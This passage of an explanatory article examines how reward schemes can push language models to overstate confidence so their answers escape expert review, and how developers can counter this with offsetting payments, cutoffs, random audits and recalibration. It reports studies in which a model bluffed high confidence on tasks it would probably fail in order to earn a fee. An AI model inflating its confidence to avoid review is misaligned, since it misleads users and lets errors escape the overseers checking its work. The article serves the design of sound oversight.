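| 90% | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 2.10 |

Experts now have to check answers with a 67% to 75% chance of being right, which the original scheme would have placed at level 2. The guarantee also removes the reward for improving an answer whose chance stays below 75%. Under the ordinary UCL marks, improving that chance from 20% to 70% raises the best average mark from 0.2 to 0.8. With the guaranteed mark, the best average mark stays at 1. Tan and colleagues use the term "best effort" for the requirement that a better chance of being right should always bring a higher expected reward. The guaranteed mark doesn't meet this requirement, so the model could write nonsense on a hard question without losing marks.

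These calculations show which strategy earns the most reward, but training may not find it. The closest experimental evidence comes from *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026), which gave a language model an incentive through its prompt. The model earned a fee whenever a simulated user let it do a task, whether or not it succeeded. The researchers told the model its true chance of success, as in the urn experiments with people, and it could report either high or low confidence.

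The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of the tasks it would probably complete. It could have earned more by bluffing more often, but it underestimated how readily the user would accept a confident report.

Arghal and colleagues then used multiple-choice maths questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. Its average confidence was about 10 percentage points above its accuracy when they simply asked how confident it was, and 19 points above when the fee depended on its answer. Its confidence also became worse at predicting which answers were right. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right without the fee and 74% with it. This shows that a model can respond to such an incentive when it reads about it. Any claim that training with a similar reward would have the same effect is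 still an inference.

### Cancelling the incentive or allowing for it

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) analysed this problem for human experts. In his example, a mayor will move an outdoor ceremony to a banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so he has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain. Boutilier's solution adds a payment that offsets this interest, so that the forecaster's total reward is again a proper score.

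In the UCL example, the developer could add 0.5 marks to every level 1 answer. This cancels the model's incentive to avoid review and restores the threshold of 67%. But the developer must know how many marks avoiding a review is worth to the model. If it is worth 0.8, adding 0.5 leaves an incentive of 0.3 marks and a threshold of about 57%. Boutilier shows that someone who knows the expert's interest only roughly can limit misreporting but can't generally rule it out.

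In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) keep the incentive to avoid review but change which confidence reports escape it. Suppose a model's reward is correctness minus the Brier score, plus 0.01 for avoiding a review. The developer wants experts to review every answer with less than an 80% chance of being right. If reports of 80% or more escape review, the model can avoid review on an answer with a 71% chance by claiming 80%. The false claim lowers its expected score by 0.09², or 0.0081, but avoiding review adds 0.01.

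If the developer accepts only reports of 90% or more, a model that reports 90% for an answer with an 80% chance of being correct loses 0.01 in score, exactly what it gains by escaping review. For less reliable answers, it would lose more than it gains. The rule therefore separates answers above 80% from those below, even though the model reports 90% for every answer with a chance between 80% and 90%. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a suitable cutoff exists for every strictly proper score, as long as the gain from escaping review is small enough. In this example the limit is 0.04, because above that the model would gain by reporting 100% even for some answers below 80%.

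The same idea works with the UCL marks. If levels 1 and 2 both trigger a review, and avoiding review is worth 0.5 marks, level 3 becomes the best choice when the chance of being correct is above 70%, so experts see every answer below that. But this solution also depends on knowing how much avoiding review is worth and on the model estimating its chances accurately.

### Keeping review out of the reward

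A simpler remedy is to give the model its ordinary marks regardless of reviews. The thresholds then stay at 67% and 80%, and the developer doesn't need to work out what a review is worth.

Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested a review rule of this kind, with a larger model as the reviewer instead of a person. Small models made 2,100 decisions about whether high-school students had met particular criteria in conversations about maths, and gave a probability that each decision was right. The rule passed the doubtful decisions to the larger model. For the best pair of models, agreement with human markers, corrected for chance, was 0.802, compared with 0.819 for the larger model alone, and the pair cost 76% less.

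But removing the incentive to misreport confidence doesn't make the reports informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of the three small models, used only three different confidence values and stayed close to 100% whether it was right or wrong. No review threshold could bring its results close to those of the larger model.

Reviews can also affect the reward. If users dislike waiting for an expert and rate reviewed answers lower, a developer who trains the next version on user ratings will unintentionally reward confidence. The same could happen if the developer trains only on answers that passed without review.

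### Checking a random sample of confident answers

In training, the developer usually knows the right answers. But once people start using the model, an error may go unnoticed unless someone checks the answer. If experts check only low-confidence answers, a model that is often confidently wrong will look better than it is. Checking a random sample of confident answers gives the developer an unbiased estimate of how many are wrong.

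But a small sample can miss rare errors. If 1% of level 3 answers are wrong, an expert who checks 100 of them has a 37% chance of finding no errors. Experts can also disagree about what counts as an error. In Burleigh's data, the three trained markers were split on 10% of the decisions.

A developer could also use these checks for further training. If experts check one answer in ten, multiplying the marks for checked answers by ten keeps the average reward the same. A checked level 3 answer then earns 30 marks if right and loses 60 if wrong. Many students would find this frightening and report less confidence. Fear wouldn't affect a model this way, but the rewards would vary so much that it might not learn from them. Wu and colleagues blamed noisy rewards when their model failed to adapt to changing penalties.

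### Recalibrating the reports afterwards

A developer can also correct a model's confidence reports without changing the model. If only 75% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, the developer can treat each report of 90% as 75%, or choose a review threshold that gives acceptable results on answers already checked.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses a cautious version of this method to decide which of a model's verdicts to pass to a stronger model. Accuracy may fall by at most 2 percentage points, even on a pessimistic estimate that adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured loss. Suppose a threshold loses 1 point on 400 checked answers, with a standard error of 1 point. The pessimistic estimate is about 2.6 points, so the threshold fails. With four times as many answers, the standard error would halve, the estimate would be about 1.8 points and the threshold would pass. If no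 threshold passes, every verdict goes to the stronger model.

Recalibration can't recover distinctions that the model didn't report. In the example where each review deducts 0.5 marks, level 2 covers chances of being right from 50% to 80%. The developer may learn that 65% of those answers are right, but can't tell an answer with a 52% chance from one with a 78% chance, and so has to review all of them or none. Arghal and colleagues estimated how much such losses matter by combining their model's measured behaviour with their theory. A user who accepted its reports as accurate lost 68% of the benefit she would have had from an honest model. Even if she had known exactly how it misreported, 71% of that loss would have remained.

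The developer must also reward the model on its original confidence reports, before any correction. UCL's score adjustment gave students less reason to choose the right certainty level, and rewarding a model on its corrected reports would weaken its incentive in a similar way. A correction based on one kind of question may fail on another, so the developer needs a new set of checked answers whenever the model or its tasks change.

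### Gender differences and other subgroups

The research on gender concerns differences between women and men in their attitudes to risk, their knowledge and their confidence in particular subjects. We can't use it to predict how a trained model will report its confidence, because a model has no gender and its reward doesn't depend on how women or men feel about losing marks.

But the research does show why an average for everyone can be misleading, and this also applies to models. Matta and colleagues note that a model can look calibrated on a whole test but be badly calibrated on some of its topics. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in 100 medical answers and 100 legal ones. If 95 of the medical answers and 65 of the legal ones are right, its overall accuracy is 80%. Reviewers who check only answers with stated confidence below 75% would miss all 35 legal errors.

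Developers may also want to check subgroups of the people affected by a model's answers. If a model that marks essays is overconfident about those by students writing in a second language, its errors on those essays will escape review more often than its errors on others. Developers can look for this by comparing the model's stated confidence with its accuracy for each group.

Chance alone can produce large gaps in small groups. If 50 answers each have an 80% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 80% by more than 10 percentage points about one time in 20. A developer who checks 20 such groups should expect about one to look badly calibrated even if none is, and should test that group again on new answers before changing the review rule.
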